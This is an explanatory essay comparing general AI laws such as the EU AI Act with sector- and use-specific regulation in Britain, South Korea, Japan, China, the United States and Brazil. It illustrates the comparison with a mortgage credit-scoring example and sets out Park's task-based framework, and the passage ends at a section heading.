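# Tailored or Universal Rules for AI: The Positions, the Evidence and What Each Would Require

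## What it means to govern AI by context

AI regulation is the law that governs how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments disagree about how uniform that law should be across different uses of AI. The European Union (EU) has written one act for nearly all AI systems, while the United Kingdom leaves each use to the laws and regulators of its field. Governments also disagree about how much of it should be the same in every country.

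Much of the disagreement comes from the different ways AI systems can do harm. A driverless car can kill a pedestrian. A credit-scoring tool can turn applicants down because of their race or sex without giving them a reason they could contest. A chatbot can reproduce an author's copyrighted text or help a criminal write malicious code. A regulator could find some of the car's faults through road tests, but would have to compare refusal rates between groups of applicants to find the credit tool's faults.

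Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, bases a regulatory scheme on this observation in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023). He sorts AI by the task it performs and gives each kind its own regulatory aim. Machines that act on their own should be safe, systems that allocate loans or jobs should be fair and explainable, and systems that generate text or images should not infringe rights or be easy to misuse. He objects that a general AI law, which sets common duties for AI across many sectors, applies every aim to every system. Under the EU's AI Act, the best-known general law, he writes, a self-driving lift must be fair and a hiring tool must be safe merely because both contain AI.

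The European Commission, which drafted the Act, reasoned from the causes of risk. According to Park, it found in its impact assessment that risky AI systems share traits such as opacity, unpredictability and dependence on data, and concluded that they should share a set of duties. These positions conflict less than they seem to. An opaque model is hard to inspect whether it steers a car or prices a loan, so a duty to keep records could sensibly apply to both, but the test of acceptable performance would have to differ. It is therefore more useful to ask which requirements should be common and which should vary.

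### Four ways to tailor a rule

The term "context-specific" comes from British policy, where it refers narrowly to regulating AI by what it does in a particular use. In a 2023 white paper that Park quotes, the government wrote, "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." In wider debate, people use the term for at least four kinds of tailoring.

A legislature can tailor AI rules by use or sector. Sector rules cover one field, and that field's existing regulator usually enforces them. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes how the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, for example, classifies AI medical devices by their risk to patients. Use and sector overlap, but a rule for one use can apply across sectors. A rule on hiring tools, for instance, would cover hospitals, banks and supermarkets, because they all hire people.

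Other rules target a particular technology. China's regulation of recommendation algorithms applies wherever companies use them, including to rank news, set prices and assign work to delivery riders. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, compared the Chinese and European approaches while the AI Act was still a draft, and called rules of this type "vertical" and general laws "horizontal". Many writers also call sector rules vertical, which can obscure a difference in the expertise regulators need. A hospital regulator knows medicine, while an official who oversees recommendation algorithms has to understand software used in many industries.

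Rules can also be tailored to a country or culture. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require output to conform to the state's "Core Socialist Values", a duty that no other government in this comparison would copy. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the University of Turku, traces such differences to each country's values, industry structure and institutions. Of these, only values are cultural in the usual sense. A federal country may end up with fifty rules where a unitary one has a single rule, even if everyone's moral convictions are the same.

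The newest kind of tailoring sets rules by the capability of the model or the size of its developer. It exists because of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Their developers cannot know every use in advance, so rules written for one use are hard to apply to these models. Legislators have turned to the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability. The news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reproduces a comparison that Japanese officials drew up in November 2026. Under the EU's Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10<sup>25</sup> operations upward, while laws in California and other American states start at 10<sup>26</sup>.

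Whether rules should vary with company size is more contentious. Google asked the same Japanese officials to apply safety standards to every company, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The EU has moved toward relief for business with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that lightens the AI Act's burdens. Sun reads it as a response to an industry made up largely of small firms. The case for relief is strong when the concern is cost, but weaker when the concern is what a model can do, since a small company's model can be as useful to an attacker as a large company's.

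Park would avoid defining general-purpose models. He divides a system's life into a learning phase, where the legal problems concern copyright and personal data, and a deployment phase, where the law can apply to a specific task. Some dangers fit neither phase well. For example, a model that can find flaws in banking software has that ability before anyone deploys it. Park allows for this by having national AI safety institutes test powerful models against international standards, but those tests depend on a model's capabilities, which his task categories leave out.

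Every kind of tailoring also has to settle who is responsible for each duty. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that ranks applicants with it is a deployer. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its use or product type triggers the strictest duties short of a ban. The provider of such a system must document how it works and, before selling it, put it through a conformity assessment to check that it meets the legal requirements. Deployers have a separate, shorter list of duties. Japanese officials face the same choice between the developer of a model and companies that only build that model into their own services. According to 日本時事新聞, they are wary of placing the developer's duties on those companies.

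These choices are independent. A rule can cover a single technology and still be the same in many countries. The United Nations forum on vehicles, for example, writes technical regulations only for vehicles, and dozens of states apply them. A rule can also be general within one country and exist nowhere else, or be part of a general law but apply only above a capability threshold. Making one choice commits a government to little on the others. Sun finds rules requiring disclosure of AI-generated content through labels in the AI Act, in Chinese regulation and in proposals by American states, although these three systems agree on little else.

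### Two meanings of "universal"

People who call for universal rules may want a single law for all AI within a country, or a single regime for all countries. Park separates the two, and the distinction matters because he opposes uniform rules across uses within a country but wants common international standards for measuring risk and wants countries to accept each other's test results.

Internationally, he describes two competing designs, a central United Nations body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency and a network of national institutes that would each test models by compatible methods. Neither design requires members to adopt a general AI law. A treaty could cover one narrow matter, such as tests of the most capable models, and leave credit scoring and medical devices to each country.

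Britain has no general AI statute, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation at home. It plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek that agreement. This position is consistent once the two meanings are separated, because ministers can hold both that a bank regulator should handle AI in banking and that no country can control highly capable models by itself.

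The EU is hard to classify because its AI Act applies across sectors and in all 27 member countries. The Act is domestic law for a company in Lyon, but it is also a working example of governments agreeing on shared rules. It may also influence practice outside the EU without any treaty, since companies that sell worldwide may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

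### Where six governments stand

The table compares six governments on these dimensions. The entries for the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan describe November and December 2026. The entries for the EU, China and the United States are based mainly on Sun's account of early 2026. The Japanese comparison from November confirms the computation thresholds in Europe and the American states.

| Government | General AI law | Rules that vary by use, technology or capability | Preferred route to international rules |
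|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, the AI Act | Product and sector laws continue beside it; extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Council of Europe convention; G7 and OECD |
| United Kingdom | No | Existing laws and regulators, field by field; proposed powers over AI companies | Common safeguards through the G20 |
| China | No | Separate regulations for recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and other cases, with a shared registry | United Nations |
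| United States | No federal law | Federal agencies by sector; state laws on discrimination and on the largest models | G7 and OECD; network of AI safety institutes |
| South Korea | Yes, the AI Basic Act | Amendments to existing laws; a separate law planned for defence and security | Strategic cooperation with other governments |
| Japan | In form only: a promotion law without penalties | Sector laws and guidelines; planned duties for providers of advanced AI | Guidelines that follow international norms; alignment with foreign rules |

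Every row describes a mixture of tailored and universal rules. Even Europe's general law, the AI Act, treats the three systems from the opening differently. The Act exempts vehicles from most of its provisions and leaves them to vehicle law. Credit scoring counts as high-risk and is subject to the full set of duties. The chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and the underlying model's developer has separate duties.

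Even a general law depends on context, because somebody must decide which category each system belongs in, and that decision is hard. Al-Maamari cites a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe of more than 100 AI systems. Analysts classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk under the European scheme, but could not place the remaining 40 percent. In South Korea, companies were still worried about the criteria for "high-impact" AI six months after the AI Basic Act took effect, according to the business daily 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

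The Korean law also did not stop legislators from writing more AI bills. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) counts 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months of the current parliament, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The danger is fragmentation, in which uncoordinated rules or institutions on one matter overlap, conflict or leave gaps. In November 2026 South Korea's national AI strategy committee told ministries to amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. It made an exception for defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover.

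Japan has moved in the opposite direction but reached a similar position. Its 2025 law applies across the economy, but its main purpose is to promote AI, and the Cabinet Office briefing *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) presents it as an addition to the criminal code and sector laws. In November 2026 a government working group rejected a single law covering all AI risks as "not appropriate", but proposed binding duties for providers whose models could play a central part in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government plans to submit a bill to parliament. Companies would face penalties for defying government orders or requests for reports, but not for developing or using AI as such.

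Britain is adding a similar layer. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded that the existing framework might not always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A month later ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). China reached its mixture from the opposite starting point. Its separate regulations share one registry, where companies must file information about their algorithms. In the United States the White House opposes a new federal AI regulator and has asserted that federal law displaces state law, which is known as preemption. Sun is uncertain whether that assertion will survive in court.

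### What the evidence must answer

If every government mixes general and tailored rules, examples of each type prove little by themselves. How good a given mixture is depends on the answers to four disputed questions.

The first problem with governing AI by context is that a harm outside every regulator's field may go unaddressed. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists gaps in protection and fragmented regulation among the problems with current British safeguards. General-purpose models are the hardest case because they are used in so many fields at once.

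The corresponding risk of a general law is that it duplicates existing rules. The maker of an AI medical device must already comply with medical-device law, and a second set of duties may make the device safer or only add paperwork. The EU's experience with machinery and medical devices can show which of these happens.

Either approach needs enforcement, because even a well-drafted rule does little if nobody can check whether companies obey it. The Japanese working group recorded that some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under the 2025 law, which gave officials no penalty to impose. Under Europe's general law, Al-Maamari notes, national regulators differ in capacity, so the same rules may be enforced more strictly in one member state than in another.

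The last dispute concerns the cost of differing rules. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary asked the working group for a system in which one model evaluation and one report would count in every country. Companies have an obvious interest in such a system, and testing the same model repeatedly may not make it any safer. But differing rules can also reflect differing risks, or let one government try what another has not. Judging whether differing rules are justified requires measuring both what companies spend on complying with them and what protection people would lose if the rules were the same.

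## The case for one general AI law

The fullest official argument for a general AI law is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft of the AI Act and compared several ways of regulating AI. The Commission started from the technology. It identified five features of AI systems and connected each with a way in which existing law can fail:

- Opacity: even experts often cannot tell how a system reached its output, so a breach of the law is hard to notice and harder to prove.
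- Complexity: a system has many interacting parts, which makes it difficult to trace a fault.
- Autonomous behaviour: a system can act with little or no human intervention, which can endanger people.
- Continuous adaptation and unpredictability: some systems go on learning in use, and can develop risks that existing law does not address.
- Dependence on data: a system trained on records of past discrimination can repeat it.

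The Commission argued that these features cause similar problems in unrelated fields. Suppose an employer uses software to reject a job applicant, and a bank uses it to reject a loan applicant. The applicants may not know that software was involved. Even if they do, they cannot see how it weighed their details, and a court will expect some facts that point to discrimination before it requires the employer or bank to answer the claim. Regulators faced the same obstacle in 2021, because companies had no general duty to document how such software worked. A duty to keep records would help both applicants, so there is little reason to write separate versions for hiring and lending.

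Common duties would also give people similar protection wherever AI affects them. Existing discrimination law can work, as it did in 2018 when a Finnish tribunal prohibited a credit company from using certain statistical methods in its scoring. But it mostly takes effect after the harm has occurred, and the Commission warned that a faulty system could violate many people's rights before any authority acted. Existing law also puts most of the burden on the organisation that uses a system. The EU's data protection regulation does not directly bind the company that built the system, although that company may be best placed to find a bias in the training data.

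One argument for a general law is that it would give businesses legal certainty. A developer may not know which safeguards to build in, and its customer may be unable to fix a flaw in the design. Existing law often does not settle which of them is responsible. The Commission's survey evidence for this argument is mixed. In one European survey, 69 percent of companies named a need for new laws or regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI. In a German survey of 500 companies, 87 percent favoured regulation based on risk, but 54 percent also thought regulating AI inhibits innovation.

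The Commission also expected member states to legislate separately if the EU did nothing. Malta already had a voluntary certification scheme, Denmark was testing a data ethics seal, and a German commission had proposed five levels of regulation. A company selling across Europe might have had to satisfy all of them, which would have been hardest for small companies. This argument mattered legally because the EU's power to pass the Act rests mainly on a treaty article about the internal market. It supports common rules across countries, but not necessarily across uses of AI. The 27 member states could have shared one law on AI in credit scoring and another on AI in lifts, and still had a single market.

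The case for covering many uses in one law depends heavily on the danger that separate laws would leave gaps. The Commission considered legislating sector by sector and conceded that this would probably protect people better in the cases covered, since legislators could tailor the duties to each use. It still preferred a general law, because the sector-by-sector approach would give people no new protection wherever legislators had not yet acted.

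That comparison was not entirely fair to sector rules. In the option as the Commission defined it, each sector law could define AI differently and regulators would have no common forum, but a government could legislate by sector and still provide a shared definition and a forum. The Commission also rejected a law imposing the full duties on every AI system, which it considered disproportionate. It chose a general law with a list of high-risk uses. Such a list can also have gaps, but officials can fill them faster because they can add a use to the list instead of starting a new law.

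### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans the practices at the highest level. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

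High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones, and a system can fall into this tier in two ways. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, the first is by being a safety component of a product, such as a lift or toy, that already needs an outside body's approval under the laws listed in Annex I. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services such as credit.

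A third level carries only transparency duties. Providers must disclose that a chatbot is a machine and mark generated content so that software can detect it. The Act adds no duties for most other systems, such as spam filters. It regulates general-purpose models separately.

Under Article 8, every high-risk system must meet seven requirements, one in each of Articles 9 to 15. The right-hand column below shows how a company might apply them to a credit-scoring tool.

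| Article | Requirement | Example for a credit-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, such as refusing people who would have repaid, and reduce them |
| 10 | Data governance | Check past loan records for bias and for groups with too few cases |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the design, the training data, the tests and their results |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Make the tool log its operation automatically |
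| 13 | Information for deployers | Tell the bank how accurate the tool is and where it is unreliable |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a loan officer interpret a score and override it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test error rates and protect the tool against tampering |

### One credit-scoring tool, step by step

Suppose a software company sells a bank a tool that predicts whether mortgage applicants will repay. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

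They first need to classify the tool. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a tool used only for lending to companies would fall outside it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), mortgage scoring is high-risk whether a bank builds its own model or buys one, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. Having a person review the scores does not change the classification, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A model that calculates how much capital the bank must hold against its loans is typically not high-risk unless the bank also uses it to score borrowers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

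The provider cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3) for the scoring tool. The exemption covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. Software that only sorted incoming mortgage forms by type might qualify. But the scoring tool profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics, here their financial reliability, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* points out that no system that profiles people can use the exemption.

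The provider then has to meet the requirements in the table and set up a quality management system, which covers how it designs, tests and corrects its products. It also has to prepare documentation, for which Park counts sixteen kinds of information in the Act's annex, from the origin and labelling of the training data to signed test reports and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

The next step is the conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself under the procedure in *Article 43*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. No outside body has to examine the tool before the bank uses it. The provider signs a declaration that the tool complies, attaches the CE mark found on European products and registers the tool in an EU database. This keeps costs down, but the company assessing the tool also wants to sell it,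 so protection depends on whether regulators later inspect the file.

Under Article 26, the bank using the tool must follow the provider's instructions, enter suitable data, keep the logs and assign trained staff with the authority to overrule a score. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. Because it is scoring individuals for credit, it must assess the effects on their fundamental rights before first use. Applicants it refuses can ask it to explain the tool's part in the decision.

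Both companies then have to monitor how the tool performs. If it begins refusing far more young applicants after a rise in interest rates, the bank's staff may notice first. They have to alert the provider, which must investigate, correct the tool if it breaches the Act and report any serious incident to the authorities. If the bank substantially modifies the tool or builds its own, it becomes a provider and has both sets of duties.

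No company has yet had to carry out this sequence. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems, which amendments in 2026 postponed. The Commission's predictions about how well these duties would protect people are still untested.

### Is AI one thing to regulate?

Park calls the Commission's starting claim, that AI systems share five features that cause harm, "scientifically unsubstantiated". He argues that these features are neither unique to AI nor common to all of it. Only systems that keep learning adapt continuously, and only some systems act autonomously. Complexity is a general feature of modern society. Opacity matters to a person whom a system has scored, but a passenger in a driverless car may care more about safety tests and crash data.

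The Commission had already admitted that some AI systems have only some of the five features. It also noted that most systems in use at the time followed rules written by programmers. Such systems can be complicated, but they do not learn unpredictable behaviour from data. If the argument required every AI system to have all five features, it would fail on the Commission's own evidence.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Common duties can make sense if the features are frequent among high-risk systems and the same precaution helps wherever they appear. Record-keeping easily meets these conditions, but fairness meets them less easily because people disagree about what counts as a fair loan decision, and the question hardly arises for a lift.

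Park's main objection is that a uniform set of duties is disproportionate. He cites an estimate prepared for the Commission that compliance and verification would cost 30.5 percent of what a company invests in a high-risk system, plus up to €330,000 for a quality management system. For a tool that cost €500,000 to develop, compliance and verification alone would cost about €152,500. Park argues that the Commission never showed the benefits were worth this much and left out indirect costs such as lost investment and jobs.

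The Commission answered that many diligent companies already met its minimum requirements. If so, their extra costs would be lower than the estimate suggests, but the Act would also change less at those companies. Most of its benefit would then have to come from careless companies, which are the least likely to assess themselves honestly, so enforcement would be more important.

Defenders of the Act can also reply that it already sorts systems by use and that most AI falls outside the high-risk class. Two well-known examples used against the Act fit its final text poorly. Park repeats them from the British government's 2023 white paper as low-risk systems that the Act treats as high-risk. One is a system that spots superficial scratches on machinery in critical infrastructure, but Annex III covers safety components of that infrastructure, and a cosmetic check is not one. The other is a clothing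 retailer's chatbot, which ordinarily has only transparency duties.

Article 6(3) narrows the class further by exempting some systems based on what they contribute to a decision. The exemption applies only to Annex III uses, not to products such as lifts. Providers judge for themselves whether it applies and must document their reasons, as the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* shows. Systems that stay in the class face the same seven requirements, whether they mark exams or score borrowers, so sorting by use answers only the part of Park's objection that concerns who is covered.

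The Act defines its duties in flexible terms. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, which can differ between a lift and a credit score. This makes the common duties less rigid than Park suggests when he writes that the Act demands fair lifts. But he also identifies a drawback of flexible wording, which is that providers have to decide what each such term requires of their product. He counts 230 uses of "appropriate" and 284 of "relevant" in the May 2024 text.

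The general law's duties are proportionate only if they are adapted to each use. Technical standards were supposed to settle how, because regulators presume that a system built to an official European standard complies with the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Until those are finished, companies cannot tell how far the duties will be adapted to their uses or plan for them, and the law cannot provide much of the legal certainty that the Commission promised.

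### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea adopted the European idea of a general law with stricter duties for certain uses, but with much weaker enforcement. Its legislators disagreed about how closely to follow Europe. Park, who criticised an early bill in the Korean press, reports that supporters of the technology industry thought the bill copied the EU too closely, while the country's human rights commission wanted it to copy more. That bill expired in May 2024. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act that December, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

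Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* groups the law with the EU's Act and Colorado's since-repealed one. The Korean law covers three areas, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*: high-impact AI in critical sectors, safety at the most capable models and transparency about generated content. None of these areas is a list of banned practices like the one in the EU's Act. The categories can overlap, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes, so a powerful system in a sensitive use can have two sets of duties. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for American exporters, describes the law as combining industrial promotion with baseline obligations. The EU's Act puts less emphasis on promoting industry.

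The largest difference is in the penalties. Korean officials normally order a company to correct a breach before they fine it, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Digital Watch. The EU's highest fines reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists defying a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a Korean fine. Even these fines pose little immediate threat, because the government announced a grace period of at least one year for fines and fact-finding investigations (Yoo, 2026), so neither would begin before late January 2027. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the science ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium" in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

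South Korea and the EU both rely on companies to check themselves, but European regulators will be able to impose far larger penalties on those that do it badly. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for lawyers, overstates the contrast when it describes the European system as one of extensive government evaluations before launch. The credit-scoring provider in the example above evaluates its own tool.

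Brazil's bill went further than the EU's Act. Brazil's lower house approved a lenient bill in 2021, but the Senate asked a commission of legal experts for a stricter one, which it received in May 2023. Park calls that draft the most stringent version of the European model. It bans systems that pose excessive risk and adds duties for high-risk ones, as the EU's Act does. Unlike the Act, it also requires some risk assessment and governance for every AI system, shifts the burden of proof in favour of people who complain, and makes those responsible for high-risk systems strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim need not prove fault.

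This draft comes closer to regulating all AI but still reserves its heaviest duties for the riskiest systems. The Senate passed an amended bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, whose approval it needed to become law.

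## The case for separate rules for each use and technology

Lawyers argued about whether a new technology deserves its own law long before they argued about AI. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, the American appeals judge Easterbrook (1996) compared internet law to a law-school course on horses. Courts hear cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about contract or injury law. Easterbrook also expected lawyers' predictions about computers to be wrong, and he advised them to improve the general law of property and apply it to the new technology. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that a technology can remove a fact on which an old rule relies. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography. A website at the time could not tell, so the same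 rule did not work online. Lessig added that programmers had designed the internet that way and that a government could push them to change the design.

Their dispute suggests a test for when AI needs its own rules. No special law is needed where an existing rule works as well on software as on people, but legislators have a reason to write one where the rule relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for software. The answer can differ between uses, which is why many governments have been reluctant to start with a general AI law.

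In 2019, a Swiss federal working group, which Park describes, argued that choosing AI over another technology does not by itself justify legal intervention, and that the state should look at the effects of each application. Israel's government favors what it calls a "modular" approach, in which each regulator identifies the AI systems in its own field and an expert body guides all the regulators.

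### Britain's five principles

The best-known version of the approach comes from the UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers wrote no legal definition of AI, left regulators to decide what counts as AI in their own fields, and created no new regulator. Computing's *UK aims for 'agile' AI regulation* names the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority among the existing bodies that were to develop their own approaches.

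To keep those approaches consistent, the government gave every regulator the same five principles, which Macfarlanes, a law firm, lists by name:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably, and its operator should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, where it matters, how the system reaches its results.
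- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unlawfully.
- Accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should answer for the system.
- Contestability and redress: people whom a decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

These principles apply to all sectors, but their meaning varies between them. A medical regulator might take fairness to mean that a diagnostic tool must work equally well on dark and light skin. A financial regulator might be more concerned with whether lenders overcharge customers who rarely switch banks.

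The principles have no legal force, so a regulator can act on them only through powers it already has. The UK government said in 2023 that it expected eventually to give regulators a duty to have regard to the principles, but ministers have not introduced a bill to do this. In its February 2024 consultation response, the government offered regulators £10 million to build their AI expertise, a small sum to share among bodies that oversee most of the economy.

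Park prefers Britain's approach to Europe's but finds its principles as hard to apply as the AI Act's flexible wording.

Britain still handles most uses of AI this way. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the IAPP found no AI bill in the government's legislative programme of May 2026. Ministers preferred to put AI provisions into bills on particular subjects, according to DLA Piper (2026). One of these, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let companies try out AI products under supervision. The trials are for sectors where existing rules "currently slow innovation", according to official notes quoted by Lewis Silkin (2026). They would relax rules, so they would do little for people whom no rule yet protects.

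Calls for new duties have mainly concerned the most capable models. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers disagreed about how far such duties should go. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October 2026, the AI minister announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026). A week later the government proposed new cybersecurity powers over AI companies. It will set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

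*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British framework. For example, developers have no general duty to report serious incidents, and officials have no statutory right to obtain a model for testing. The government's AI Security Institute tests new models only because their developers cooperate.

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law on these models in December. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he feared developers would respond by withholding their newest models from Britain. This argument about bargaining power does not show that existing regulators can control such models, and it would not apply to a law on British banks or employers, which cannot easily leave.

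### The credit-scoring tool under British law

Suppose the software company from the earlier example sells its mortgage-scoring tool to a bank in Leeds. The bank's duties arise because it lends money, treats customers differently from one another and processes personal data, so nobody has to decide whether the tool is high-risk, or even whether it is AI.

Financial law comes first, since the bank needs authorisation to offer mortgages. Under the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), it must check that each borrower can afford the repayments, taking account of income and spending, so a high score from the tool is not enough. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires the bank to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. If the bank uses its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold, the Prudential Regulation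 Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, also expects its important models, whether built or bought, to be validated by staff independent of their developers.

Suppose the tool relies heavily on postcodes and approves 80 percent of white applicants but only 60 percent of Black applicants. Under the Equality Act 2010, the bank may have discriminated indirectly, even if the software never received anyone's race. The bank could argue that using postcodes is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as limiting defaults. That defence would be weak if other data predicted repayment almost as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

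The Act treats age differently. Financial firms may take age into account if they assess risk using relevant information from a source they can reasonably rely on. So if the tool began refusing many more young applicants after a rise in interest rates, as in the European example, the bank might have a defence that it would not have for a gap between racial groups. A legislature can make such a specific choice when it writes law for one field, whereas under a common duty to prevent bias somebody else has to make it.

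Data protection law also requires the bank to assess the risks to people's rights before it starts scoring them on this scale, and to tell applicants how it uses their data. Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions in 2025, so a bank may now let software decide most applications alone. If it does, it must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. These particular safeguards do not apply if a loan officer already plays a meaningful part in every decision.

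An applicant refused a loan in Leeds can take unfair treatment to the Financial Ombudsman Service, misuse of her data to the Information Commissioner's Office and discrimination to a county court. In court she would face the obstacle that the European Commission identified in 2021, because she needs facts that suggest discrimination and one refusal letter will rarely contain them. The pattern is visible only across thousands of applications. In Lessig's terms, the law assumes that a victim can find such facts, and software can defeat that assumption because a scoring model doesn't make revealing remarks, as a biased loan officer might.

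| Question | EU, once the high-risk duties apply | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have to classify the tool? | Yes, it is high-risk under Annex III | No, the duties follow from lending and data use |
| Who checks it before use? | Mainly the software company, which assesses itself | Mainly the bank |
| What must the software company do? | Meet the seven requirements, document the tool and register it | Little directly, unless it handles personal data or supplies credit references |
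| Does human review change the duties? | The tool remains high-risk | Some safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply |
| What can a refused applicant ask for? | An explanation of the tool's part in the decision | Her data and, if software alone decided, human intervention |
| When do the duties begin? | December 2027 | They already apply |

The table compares the AI Act alone with all of the relevant British law, which makes Britain look slightly better than it should. European banks also have to obey lending, discrimination and data protection law. The AI Act adds to those laws, mainly by putting obligations on the software company. In Britain, the bank has to get the information it needs through its contract with that company. A large bank can insist on seeing test results, but a small building society may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

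Credit scoring is also a favourable example for the British approach, because finance has well-funded regulators with wide powers. Even so, two of the three bodies of law in the example, equality and data protection law, apply to almost every organisation in the country rather than to one sector. These general laws do not single out AI, which is close to what Easterbrook recommended. Much of what people call Britain's sector-based approach depends on them.

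### Park's framework

Park offers the most detailed plan for tailoring rules by use. He calls it "contextual, coherent, and commensurable". Contextual means that duties should depend on the task a system performs. Coherent means that all systems with similar tasks should have the same legal objective, whichever ministry regulates them. Commensurable means that rules should use shared measurements, so that a regulator in Seoul can understand a test result from London.

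His two phases are learning and deployment, and he divides deployment into tasks by how they affect people. Three of his categories, allocative, punitive and cognitive, belong to a larger class he calls discriminative AI, meaning software that classifies or scores.

| Phase or task | Examples | Objective | Main way to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Training a model on web pages | Clear liability for using data, copyrighted works and personal information | Legal exceptions that define permitted uses |
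| Autonomous | Driverless cars, lifts, surgical robots | Safety | Safety tests, warnings and crash recorders |
| Allocative | Hiring, university admission, credit scoring | Fairness and explainability | Similar error rates for different groups |
| Punitive | Sentencing, fraud detection, immigration control | Accuracy and explainability | A high share of correct accusations in every group |
| Cognitive | Medical imaging, face recognition | Accuracy, robustness and privacy | Good performance for every group and in unfamiliar conditions |
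| Generative | Writing, translation, image generation | Less infringement and misuse | Watermarks, detection tools and content filters |

In the learning phase, Park mostly wants to reduce legal obstacles. He supports exceptions in copyright and data protection law to cover training, because he thinks the benefits of training to society outweigh its drawbacks. He is stricter about what a model produces. Studies he cites found that 0.007 to 4.85 percent of generative models' output reproduced existing text word for word. Copyright owners would object that by the time a model reproduces their work, the developer has already used it without paying. Park leaves much of that dispute to each country and lists several ways to settle it, from broader exceptions to collective royalties.

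A system can perform more than one task. A driverless car, for example, uses cognitive AI to recognise pedestrians and autonomous AI to steer. Park would apply the rules for each task separately, so the rules for cognitive AI would require the car to recognise people of every skin colour. This answers the common objection that tailored rules would let car makers ignore discrimination because vehicle law is about safety.

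#### Why the task changes the test

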